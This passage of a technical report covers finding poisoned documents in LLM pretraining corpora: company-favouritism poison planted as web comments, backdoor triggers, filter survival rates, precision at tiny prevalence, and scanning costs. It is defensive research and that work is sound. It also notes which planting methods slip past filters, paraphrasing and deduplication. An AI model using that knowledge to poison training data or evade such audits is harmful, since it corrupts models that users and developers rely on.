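If the poison arrives as comments on other people's pages, a classifier that gives each document a single score would base that score mostly on clean text. A 50-token comment is about 5% of an average document in the example corpus.

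### Why favouritism has no sharp threshold

An unpoisoned model almost never gives a backdoor's planted response to the trigger, because nothing in its training connects the two. But the clean models in the company experiment already favoured each side in about half of comparisons, and many of those comparisons were probably close. A little poison can change the outcome of the closest ones and more poison can change others, so the average rises gradually.

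Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, measured this kind of movement directly. They continued training existing models on text with false statements about capital cities and no trigger, then compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals as completions of a sentence. The preference for the false answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the average log probability per token of the false answer minus that of the true one. At *d* = 0, the model favours neither answer.

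With 500 false statements per country, a model with 500 million parameters still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But in those cases *d* had risen from −18.4 to −0.15 on average, which means the preference for the false answer rose from about one in 100 million to 46%. In the other 18 cases, *d* had risen from −16.4 to +0.30, which corresponds to a 57% preference for the false answer. If a test recorded only which answer the model preferred, the first group would appear unaffected and the second fully poisoned, although *d* had risen by similar amounts in both. With 1,000 statements per country, the model preferred the false capital every time.

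These were facts rather than preferences, and the models were trained on them in a short extra stage, so the counts do not carry over to pretraining. But they show how a yes-or-no test can make a gradual process appear to have a threshold.

The number of documents needed therefore depends on the size of the shift. Before fine-tuning, the company experiment produced a shift of about 3 points with 520 exposures, about 10 with 5,000, and nearly 19 with 52,000. A few hundred documents might be enough for a small bias, but an auditor would struggle to notice a 3-point bias because the clean models differed from each other by about that much.

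It is also unclear how such a shift would affect users. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of prepared sentences and did not count how often a model recommended the favoured company in its own words. In Tian and Rizoiu's study, eight models trained on 1,000 false statements per country preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct tests. But when a fixed program used the models' answers to yes-or-no questions to pick the capital from eight cities, it picked the false one only 3% to 21% of the time, compared with 0.3% to 7% for models trained on true statements. A strong result on a direct test may thus overstate the effect on decisions. Direct tests also missed some effects, since some facts that passed them still led to more wrong picks.

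### What survives filtering and rewriting

All of these exposures are examples that reached the training run. To estimate how many planted texts get that far, Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who posts comments on ordinary websites. They didn't post anything on real sites. They replaced existing comments in archived Common Crawl pages with poison and then applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. Their estimate has three parts:

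- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments.
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of plain text from the page.
- 5.5% of those survived the filters for language, junk and quality.

Multiplying these gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page puts a poisoned document in the corpus. For a page that has comments, the chance is about 4%. The filters did not single out the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the team did not consider significantly different from the rate for poisoned pages. Removing duplicates did not affect survival, presumably because each comment was part of a different page.

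The low survival rate can help a searcher because, at 5.5%, each planted comment in the finished corpus would correspond to about 18 in the extracted text before filtering. A searcher who finds one suspicious comment could look for related ones in the unfiltered crawl, where the pattern should be easier to see.

The estimate is rough because it covers one set of filters, and other developers use different crawlers. Some websites also block automated comments in ways that an archived page does not reveal, so the real figure may be lower. In the same analysis, the team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages. Ad networks insert the content only when a browser loads the page, so the sales language in a crawled corpus comes from the pages themselves.

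Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages one paragraph at a time. The gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, but claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against the backdoor that researchers have studied most, but a poor one against favouritism. It also removes the original wording, which a searcher could have matched across pages, so it is better to search the text before it is rewritten.

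### Planted praise and sincere praise

One of the poisoned examples is a claim that pilots would rather fly Boeing planes than Airbus planes. An aviation enthusiast could sincerely write the same sentence, and it would have the same effect on the model.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, showed that text written for human readers can produce favouritism. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles and ordinary post-training in English, they asked the model questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. Almost 80% of the time, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. A random sample of Chinese web text also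 made the answers more favourable, but by less.

The 6,400 articles are close in number to the exposures behind a ten-point shift in the company experiment, but the two figures are hardly comparable. The researchers used whole articles and did not dilute them with other text. More importantly, the government had scripted the articles to influence newspaper readers. Waight and colleagues consider the mechanism similar to data poisoning, but note that it does not require any intent to influence a model.

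Corpora contain a great deal of such text. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, the same researchers matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, to material that the state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) found 118 million state media articles in the FineWeb corpora, which are also public. State media made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025. At that share, the example corpus would contain 19 million such articles, compared with a few thousand planted examples. Removing all state media articles would discard a large share of the text in some languages, including 17.8% of pages in Uyghur.

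Li and colleagues identified these articles by web address, using a database that classifies outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. This avoids judging whether each article sounds like propaganda, but a list of known government and news sites would miss most of the copies, because only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from such sites. Classifications also change. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled. That decision changed the label of more than half of the US state media pages in the English data.

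Testing the model does not settle the matter either, because there is no neutral model to compare it with. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the training data of two Olmo models, then asked the models which of two entities was more popular. The models' rankings followed the counts closely, with average rank correlations of 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The study measured judgments of popularity rather than preference, but it shows that how a model ranks an entity correlates with the amount of ordinary writing about it.

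Models also acquire brand preferences that nobody is known to have planted. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and, separately, to recommend one and then pick a favourite. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the brand named most often. For running shoes, models named Nike and picked Brooks. In three open model families, preference tuning moved choices towards the picked brands by 11 to 24 points, although the tuning data contained almost no brand comparisons. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used to tune one of the families and found three preferred answers that recommended one of those brands. The test differs from the one in the company experiment, but a ten-point shift is not enough to suggest that someone tampered with the data.

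A developer who wants a more even-handed model can measure a preference and try to correct it without knowing where it came from. Establishing poisoning requires evidence of the author's purpose, and most of that evidence is outside the text, in who posted it, when, and where else it appeared. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers compare successive crawls of the same page to spot newly added comments, and treat comments separately from the main text. A sudden burst of similar praise across unrelated sites would be good evidence of a campaign, but not that the campaign was aimed at language models, since people used comment spam to influence human readers long before chatbots were trained on it.

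## Recall and false alarms when poison is this rare

A searcher has time to check the origins of only a small number of documents, so a filter has to choose which ones. When poison is this rare, almost all the documents it chooses will be clean, even if the filter is very accurate.

### From prevalence to precision

Let *p* be the prevalence, meaning the poison rate counted in documents. In a corpus of *N* documents, a filter with recall *r* flags *rpN* poisoned documents. If its false-positive rate is *f*, it also flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* clean ones. Precision is the poisoned flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

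precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In the example corpus, *p* is 2.5 in 100 million. A filter with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 248 of the 250 poisoned documents, along with about 10 million clean ones. Only one flag in 40,000 would be correct. Perfect recall would catch only two more poisoned documents, so improving the filter depends almost entirely on lowering the false-positive rate.

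| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 0.00025% |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 0.0025% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 2.5 in 100 million | 250 | 50% |

For a flag to have even odds of being correct, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the prevalence.

In terms of odds, the same formula means that when a filter flags a document, the odds that it is poisoned change by a factor of *r*/*f*. This ratio is a better guide to a filter than recall alone. In the simulation of planted comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, filtering removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages but also 92.8% of the unaltered ones, so *r*/*f* was only 1.02 and removal was almost no evidence that a page was poisoned.

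Precision measured in one collection can be badly wrong for another. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this with a program that looked for economic announcements by spotting sudden moves in stock-index futures. They ran it on three sets of candidate times and checked the results against official calendars. The share of detections that were false was 0% when every candidate was a real announcement, 9% when 82% were real, and 82% when 10.5% were real. Averaging the precision from the first two sets would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third. The actual precision was 18.3%, and the formula predicted 17.7%.

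It is easy to make the same mistake with tests of poison filters, because they usually contain far more poison than a real corpus. On a test set that was half poison, the filter with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99.9%. Lamerton and Roger tested a monitor whose top ratings were right 5 times in 7 at 12.5% poison and once in 3 at about 3%. But in both cases, a top rating multiplied the odds of poison by roughly 15 to 18. With the same multiplier, about one in 2.5 million top-rated documents in the example corpus would be poisoned.

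A small test also can't show that a false-positive rate is low enough. If a filter raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean documents, the searcher can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. The real corpus is a much larger test, and because nearly all of its documents are clean, the share that a filter flags is almost exactly its false-positive rate.

That share can be high even when a corpus contains no poison, so a long list of flagged documents is not evidence of poisoning. Souly and colleagues note that anomaly detection methods tend to raise false alarms because real data is full of anomalies. On image and text collections with no planted poison, the filter in *TraceGuard* removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single sources and 20% from a mixture of sources. Removing 5% of the example corpus would discard 500 million documents.

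A searcher could pass the flagged documents through further filters. If a second filter had the same error rates on the 10 million flagged documents as the first had on the whole corpus, it would leave about 10,000 clean documents and 245 poisoned ones. A third such filter would leave about 10 clean and 243 poisoned. In practice the number of false alarms would fall much more slowly, because a clean document flagged by one filter is probably unusual in a way that makes the next filter flag it too.

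### Disarming an attack and discovering one

A developer who only wants to disarm an attack can tolerate low precision. Deleting 10 million flagged documents costs 0.1% of the example corpus, and developers already discard most of what they crawl. The difficulty is recall. If an attacker planted *n* documents and *h* of them would be harmless, the filter has to remove at least a share 1 − *h*/*n*. Taking *h* as 100, the number that failed in the gibberish experiment, gives:

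| Poisoned documents planted | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

Hu and colleagues likewise write that filters need "near-perfect recall". The figures in the table are slightly too low for safety. A filter with 60% recall leaves 100 of 250 poisoned documents on average, so about half the time it leaves more. To be 95% sure of leaving no more than 100, it would need a recall of about 65%, even if its misses were independent.

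Entity favouritism has no such threshold, so partial removal still reduces it. By the estimates from the company experiment, removing 90% of 5,000 exposures would cut the shift before fine-tuning from about 10 points to about 3.

Discovering an attack takes much less recall than removing the poisoned documents, because a single confirmed hit is enough to start an investigation. If a search has recall *r* and detects each document independently, its chance of finding at least one of *n* poisoned documents is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 2% recall and 250 documents, that is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 99%. With 10,000 documents, 0.03% recall gives a 95% chance. An attacker who plants more documents to get past a removal filter also makes the attack easier to discover.

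The searcher still has to confirm the hit. With 2% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the searcher would have five poisoned documents among 10 million clean ones, too many to read. The searcher would do better to make the filter much stricter and accept the loss of recall. If the false-positive rate fell to 1 in 1 million while recall stayed at 2%, the five would be among 10,000 clean ones, which a small team could read.

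Whether a stricter threshold helps depends on how well the filter's highest scores separate poisoned documents from clean ones. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, give an example from membership inference, the related problem of working out whether a model trained on a particular document. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, replacing a small part of the data with 7,814 documents of their own. Each document had a partner of similar length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went into training. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which was trained on the same data without these documents.

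One score measured how much more probable a document was under the new model than under the official one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 3.8% of the documents that the model had trained on once. At a rate of 0.1%, it identified 0.19%, so *r*/*f* fell from 3.8 to 1.9. A second score also accounted for how noisy the measurement was for each document. At the same two rates, it identified 8.8% and 2.94%, so its *r*/*f* rose from 8.8 to 29.

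The two scores looked almost equally good by AUC, with 0.767 for the first and 0.778 for the second. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a document used in training, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Recall at very low false-positive rates is therefore a more useful measure for finding rare poison, because AUC mostly reflects how a filter ranks documents that nobody will check.

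### Documents that share a blind spot

The 99% chance of discovery assumes that detections are independent. One attacker's documents will often share a source, a style or a method of production, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss the rest. In the extreme case, a filter with 2% recall could catch every document from one attack in fifty and none from the other forty-nine, so the chance of discovering a given attack would be 2%.

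*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags high-perplexity text, using three sets of poisoned fine-tuning examples. At a false-positive rate of up to 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison in a set of multiple-choice questions and none in the other two sets. In all three sets, the poisoned examples had lower median perplexity than the clean ones.

Average recall across the three sets was about 0.9%. If that were the chance of detecting each document, a search would have about a 90% chance of catching at least one of 250. But it would almost certainly catch at least one of 250 documents like those in the first set, and would probably catch none like those in the other two. The study suggests that flagging unusually low perplexity instead might work better. That would help with these sets, but a searcher who doesn't know what the poison looks like has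 no reason to prefer flagging low perplexity over high.

For discovery, running several very different searches is therefore better than continuing to improve one. Ten searches that each had a 20% chance of exposing a given attack would together have an 89% chance, provided that they missed attacks independently of one another. Once one poisoned document is confirmed, its wording, account or website can also lead to others that share it, so a search that began with very low recall may end up finding most of the poison.

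### Reading documents at random

Random sampling gives every document the same chance of being selected, so it avoids blind spots in choosing what to read, but the sample has to be very large. For a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document, the sample size *n* must satisfy 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.95, where *p* is the fraction of documents that are poisoned. This gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, which in the example corpus is about 120 million documents, or 1.2% of the total. Reading them would take one person 1,000 years at one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

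The reader may also fail to recognise a poisoned document that looks like ordinary praise. Even if a perfect reader found nothing in a sample of 120 million documents, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that the corpus contained fewer than 250 poisoned documents. Lowering that limit to 100 would require a sample of about 300 million.

### Narrowing the search to a suspected principal

Prevalence is much higher if the searcher knows where to look. Suppose that 2 million documents in the example corpus mention a suspected principal and that all 250 poisoned documents are among them. Prevalence is then 1 in 8,000, which is 5,000 times as high as in the whole corpus. The filter with 99% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 248 poisoned documents and about 2,000 clean ones, for a precision of 11%. Random sampling also becomes practical, because a sample of 24,000 of these documents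 would have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one.

A searcher who suspects how the poison got in can narrow the search further. If the attacker posted comments on other people's pages, only documents from pages with comments need checking. If those make up 3.4% of the 2 million documents, as in the Common Crawl sample, the searcher would have 68,000 to check, and about 1 in 270 would be poisoned.

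The advantage shrinks as the list of suspects grows. With 100 possible principals, each mentioned in 2 million documents, the searcher would have to check up to 200 million documents. If only one principal were behind an attack, prevalence would be 1 in 800,000.

Narrowing can also raise the false-positive rate, because the remaining clean documents are more like the poison. A filter that rarely flags recipes or football reports may often flag advertisements for the suspected company. If the rate among the 2 million documents were 5% instead of 0.1%, the filter would flag 100,000 clean documents and precision would fall from 11% to 0.25%.

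Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such look-alikes in *DATE-LM*. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe training examples into 10,000 harmless ones and ranked them all with various methods. They scored each ranking by its average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The best method, which compared a model's internal representations of each example with those of known unsafe ones, scored 0.989. When the team added safe answers to similar harmful requests, its score fell to 0.585. The score for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe content, only fell from 0.827 to 0.817. A searcher should therefore measure false alarms again on the narrowed set rather than assume the rate for the whole corpus still applies.

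This approach also works only if the poison names the principal. That is a reasonable assumption for planted praise, but Lamerton and Roger warn that some training data could pass on a trait in ways that dataset monitoring would miss.

### Judging documents in groups

Judging similar documents together can reveal a pattern too weak to see in any one of them, because random differences between documents tend to cancel out.

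Banaei and colleagues measured how averaging scores over groups of documents affects membership inference. With single documents, their first score had an AUC of 0.767. The AUC rose to 0.949 when they compared the average score of 10 documents the model had trained on with that of 10 it hadn't, and to 0.990 with groups of 20. These results relied on the official model as a nearly perfect comparison. When they used the public checkpoint from before midtraining instead, the AUC for groups of 10 was only 0.771.

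They knew which documents belonged together, whereas a searcher has to work this out from the text, website, account or date. Sorting the example corpus into groups of 1,000 similar documents would give 10 million groups. In the best case, all 250 poisoned documents would be in one group and make up a quarter of it, which should be easy to notice. If each were in a different group, it would make up only 0.1% of that group, and grouping would not help. Grouping works especially well when the searcher suspects a particular principal, because the 2 million documents that mention it would form just 2,000 groups, few enough for people to look at a sample from each.

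Making a group larger doesn't cancel out differences that all its members share. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers outside the training data also became more probable under the new model, because it had trained on similar papers. This shift was almost twice as large as the additional effect of training on a paper itself. Press releases pose an equivalent problem in the search for poison, because companies send the same text to many sites. Investigators therefore have to compare a suspicious group with ordinary groups of the same kind, such as documents praising a rival company.

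### Measuring recall with planted test documents

Recall depends on how many poisoned documents a search missed, and sampling the unflagged documents to estimate that number is impractical. If a search had found 200 of the 250 poisoned documents, the searcher would have to read about 600 million of the remaining documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the other 50.

Two different searches can give a rough estimate of recall and of the total number of poisoned documents. Suppose one finds 40 poisoned documents and the other finds 30, with 10 in both. The second search found a quarter of the first search's documents, so its recall may be about 25%, which would put the total at 120. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the two searches miss documents independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the true total is higher.

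A more direct method is to plant test documents and count how many the search finds. The developer can add them to a copy of the corpus that no model will train on, without telling the people running the search which ones they are. If the search finds 80 of 100, its recall for documents of that kind is probably between about 71% and 87%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, the developer would have to plant about 300 documents and the search would have to find them all.

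The recall estimate applies only to poison that resembles the planted test documents, so it doesn't cover types of poison that nobody has thought of. It should work well for a known type of backdoor, such as a phrase followed by gibberish. For favouritism, the test documents should praise a real company that also receives plenty of sincere praise, because praise for an invented company would be too easy to find.

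Testing a filter only on altered or synthetic documents can also overstate its recall and understate its false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. The detector caught 86.2% of original malicious records, 97.0% of altered ones and 99.9% of synthetic ones. It wrongly flagged 19.9% of original harmless records, but only 3.2% of harmless records that had a wrapper added.

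Recall can also vary with the type of document. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, with a false-positive rate of 1%, they identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. A developer would need test documents of each type an attacker might use, and should report recall separately for each.

Researchers have used planted documents on a fairly large scale, mostly for purposes other than testing poison search. *Hubble* (2025) describes models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens with known passages inserted to study memorisation. Banaei and colleagues' experiment shows that it is practical to add thousands of known documents to an official training stage and track them. Jiao and colleagues come closer to a test of poison search, but their unsafe examples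 made up as much as 1% of the data, up to 400,000 times the prevalence in the example corpus. None of these experiments measures how many poisoned documents a search would find among billions. A developer could measure this without training a model, by planting documents and running the search.

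## What it costs to read or index the whole corpus

Searching the example corpus means running a program over 10 billion documents. The cheapest programs look up exact phrases, and the most expensive are language models that evaluate every document. Some costs depend on the size of the text in bytes. DCLM-baseline, a public web corpus, has 3.6 trillion tokens in 16.7 terabytes of text. At the same number of bytes per token, the example corpus would be about 46 terabytes.

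### Looking up an exact phrase

An exact-string index returns how many times a phrase occurs and which documents contain it. *Infini-gram* (2024) does this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly checking the middle of the list and discarding the half that can't contain the phrase. With trillions of tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

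A suffix array built on raw text takes up about six times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 44% of the text's size with an FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search genomes. It stores a compressed form of the text and only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and works out the other entries when a query needs them. Indexing 46 terabytes, about the size of the example corpus, took the equivalent of 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, or 19 hours on 75 such machines. At an illustrative $10 per machine-hour, the 50 days would cost about $12,000.

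Counting a phrase of up to 10 characters took less than 0.4 seconds, while a 1,000-character passage took 8 seconds in one corpus and 25 in another. Someone with 100 possible principals and 100 suspicious phrases for each could therefore count all 10,000 phrases in a few hours. Retrieving documents is slower, at up to 4.5 seconds for 3,000 characters. If 2 million documents mention a suspected principal, fetching them one at a time could take more than 100 days. It would be better to go through the whole corpus once and copy out every document that contains the name.

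Once one poisoned document has been confirmed, the index could also help find edited copies of it. Xu and colleagues checked whether test questions had leaked into web text by splitting each question into overlapping 50-character fragments and looking up each one. The same method could work on poisoned documents, because changing a few words leaves most of a document's fragments intact.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's whole answer instead of a single phrase and finds the longest passages in it that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages made up of the rarest words and retrieves up to 10 documents for each. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, covering every stage of training. An average answer of 458 tokens took 4.46 seconds on a machine with no GPUs. The index is stored on 40 terabytes of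 disk. This is less than six times the size of the text because the index stores tokens instead of characters. At the same ratio, the example corpus would need about 87 terabytes.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the answer. When they had a language model judge the results, it rated the first document displayed as relevant to the conversation 63% of the time. If a passage occurs in more than 10 places, the tool picks 10 at random, so a few poisoned documents among thousands of clean ones would probably not appear. A model biased towards a company can also generate praise in new words, and the matching passages may then be stock phrases from ordinary advertising.

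These searches all depend on wording, so they miss paraphrases and translations, although *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool for trillion-token corpora that allows inexact matches. In a blind scan, the searcher has no phrase to look up, which is a larger problem.

### Finding near-copies

Near-duplicate detection takes the whole corpus, without a query, and returns groups of documents that share much of their text. MinHash, the method used to deduplicate Olmo 3's data, breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words and computes a set of numbers from them. The more sequences two documents share, the more of their numbers match.

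Comparing every pair among 10 billion documents would take far too long, so programs compare only likely matches. For example, a program might store 100 numbers per document in 20 groups of five, and compare two documents only if at least one group is identical. If the documents have a share *s* of their sequences in common, the chance that they are compared is 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰. This chance is 99.96% for documents with 80% in common and 47% for documents with half in common. The job runs on ordinary processors, and the stored numbers for the example corpus would take up about 4 terabytes.

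This method would catch an attacker who put the same article on hundreds of sites, but it would miss the two kinds of poison that researchers have studied most in pretraining. Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents had little in common except the trigger phrase. If two 1,000-token pages share only a 50-token planted comment, they have under 3% of their sequences in common, and the program above would have about a 1 in 4.5 million chance of comparing them. A searcher could compare paragraphs or comments instead of whole pages, but would then find a vast number of innocent repeats, such as menus and copyright notices.

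Developers already run deduplication, so it would take little extra work to record which site each discarded copy came from and when. A searcher could then look for groups of duplicates that suddenly appeared on many unrelated sites.

### Small classifiers

A classifier gives each document a score. FastText, the common kind that needs the least compute, learns a weight for each word or pair of words and combines the weights, largely ignoring the order of the text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes it as needing orders of magnitude less compute to run than even a small language model. It can score an entire corpus on ordinary processors, but first needs labelled examples of what to look for.

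fastText's accuracy varies greatly, even for easy topics. *Essential-Web v1.0* compared fastText with topic labels from a language model on about 100 million web pages. For programming, fastText found only 25.2% of the target pages. For mathematics, it found 98.5%, but only by flagging nearly half of all pages. The language model's labels found 98.0% while flagging 0.5%. A flag from fastText roughly doubled the chance that a page was about mathematics, while the language model's label multiplied it by about 200. Planted praise would probably be harder for fastText to detect than mathematics, because planted and sincere praise use the same words.

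### Embeddings and clusters

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a document, so documents on similar subjects have similar lists. A small language model computes one for each document. The searcher can then use a known poisoned document to retrieve the most similar ones, including paraphrases that share no long phrase with it. If the searcher has no known example, a program can sort the documents into clusters for people to sample.

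*Essential-Web v1.0* reports that a 500-million-parameter model processed 189 documents per second per GPU when producing embeddings. At that speed, embedding the example corpus would take about 14,700 GPU-hours. With 1,000 numbers per document at two bytes each, the embeddings would take up 20 terabytes. The searcher needs to compute them only once, because later searches can reuse them.

Embedding clusters can fail to separate poisoned documents from clean ones because, according to earlier research, they mostly follow a page's topic rather than its format. Fake reviews of a company's products would therefore tend to fall in the same cluster as real ones. Gibberish documents might be easier to separate, unless the ordinary text at the start of each one spreads them across many topics. A short planted comment can also go undetected when a long page has only one embedding. Embedding each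 paragraph separately would help, but it would multiply the storage needed and the number of false positives.

### A language model that reads every document

A language model can answer a question about a document, such as whether it gives one-sided praise to a company or contains text that makes no sense in context. This is the most flexible method and usually the most expensive.

When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A scanner with *S* parameters therefore needs about 2*S* operations per token, or 2*SD* for a corpus of *D* tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter scanner and the example corpus:

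2 × 8 billion × 10 trillion = 1.6 × 10²³ operations

If a GPU carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, this takes 400 million seconds, or about 111,000 GPU-hours. A thousand GPUs would finish in under five days. A scanner with 100 million parameters would need about 1,400 GPU-hours.

Training is much more expensive than reading, because the training program also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. It takes about 6*N* operations per token for a model with *N* active parameters, meaning the parameters that the model uses for each token. If the model trains once on the same text that the scanner reads, the cost of the scan relative to training is:

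2*SD* / 6*ND* = *S* / (3*N*)

Scanning the corpus with an 8-billion-parameter model adds about 2.7% to the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion active parameters, and scanning it with a 100-million-parameter model adds 0.03%. If the model being trained has 8 billion parameters, the larger scanner would add a third. The scan takes the same compute whatever the size of the model being trained, so it is easier to justify for the largest models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the same point about labelling a pretraining corpus, which took about three days on eight GPUs. The labels could be used for models of any size.

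These figures are minimums because real scanners also process instructions and write out their answers. For *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read web documents and label 18 properties, including quality, country and commercial bias. The table compares the formula with measured speeds for these models and those in *Essential-Web v1.0*, scaled to 10 billion documents.

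| Reader | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours from formula | GPU-hours from measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, short labels (*Essential-Web v1.0*) | 70 | 6,900 | 39,500 |
| 0.6 billion (Idahl and colleagues) | 40 | 8,300 | 70,000 |
| 4 billion (Idahl and colleagues) | 27 | 56,000 | 103,000 |
| 32 billion, long answers (*Essential-Web v1.0*) | 1.4 | 444,000 | 2 million |

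The teams used different GPUs and settings, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The 4-billion-parameter model took almost twice as long as the formula predicts because its instructions added about 800 tokens per document, nearly doubling the text it had to process. With those tokens included, it carried out about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same speed as in the calculation above.

Small models fell much further short of their theoretical speed. The 0.6-billion-parameter model has less than a sixth as many parameters as the 4-billion one but was only about 1.5 times as fast. The length of the answer can matter more than the size of the model. *Essential-Web v1.0* switched from a 32-billion-parameter model to a 0.5-billion one, but speed rose only 3.6-fold with the same instructions and long answers. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 increased the small model's speed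 another 10-fold. A scanner should therefore output a short verdict and add an explanation only for documents it flags.

*Essential-Web v1.0* used about 90,000 GPU-hours to label 23.6 billion documents, which took about a week on 512 GPUs. Idahl and colleagues labelled around 500 million documents in 3.5 hours on 3,936 GPUs. They have published labels for more than 3 billion documents, including parts of HPLT 3.0 and Nemotron-CC, so an auditor of those corpora can start with these labels.

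However, none of those labels was designed to detect poison. A label for commercial bias would select a lot of advertising and could miss planted praise that reads like an independent opinion. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.779 for agreement with a much larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 is perfect. That is good enough for sorting training data, but it doesn't measure how often the model would recognise a poisoned document. Jiao and colleagues found that classifiers built on language models could match or beat attribution methods at some tasks, but they tested the classifiers only on small collections.

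### What the reading costs in money

At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, the theoretical minimum cost is about $330,000 for the 8-billion-parameter scan and $4,200 for the 100-million-parameter one. Each dollar added to the hourly price raises those minimums by about $111,000 and $1,400. Companies that sell access to their own models usually charge by the token instead. Every 10 cents per million input tokens adds $1 million to the cost of reading the example corpus, before any charge for the answers.

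Recent prices for capable commercial models give a rough idea of the total. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compared the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, the cheapest model that could do this cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004 per question. If judging a document cost as much as answering one question, reading the example corpus would have cost $3 billion at the first price and $4 million at the second. The comparison is loose, since a web document may be longer than a science question but take less reasoning.

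Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold per year on average. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached that score, at 75-fold per year, and slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later. If the 13-fold rate applied to reading documents, a $4 million scan would cost about $300,000 one year later.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly across the market. Posted prices for unchanged models fell by about 10% per year, and quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because newer models used more tokens to reason. At Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, the $4 million scan would still cost about $1.9 million after a year.

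The growth in reasoning affects a corpus scan less, because most of the scan's tokens are in the documents and their number is fixed. The price of the cheapest adequate model also matters more to a searcher than the average market price, so Roodman and Bye's measure is probably the better guide. But both studies judge quality with general benchmarks. If recognising subtle poison takes one of the strongest models available, the searcher will have to pay much more or wait until cheaper models can do it.

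### A cheap filter before an expensive reader

Searchers can save most of the compute with a cascade, in which a small filter reads everything and passes only suspicious documents to a larger, better model. Suppose a 100-million-parameter filter scans the example corpus and passes 1% of it, or 100 million documents, to an 8-billion-parameter model. By the formula, the filter takes about 1,400 GPU-hours and the larger model about 1,100. The total of 2,500 is about 1/44 of the GPU-hours the larger model would need to read everything.

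The saving comes at the expense of recall. If the filter passes on a share *r*₁ of the poisoned documents, and the reader recognises a share *r*₂ of those it receives, then:

recall of the cascade = *r*₁ × *r*₂

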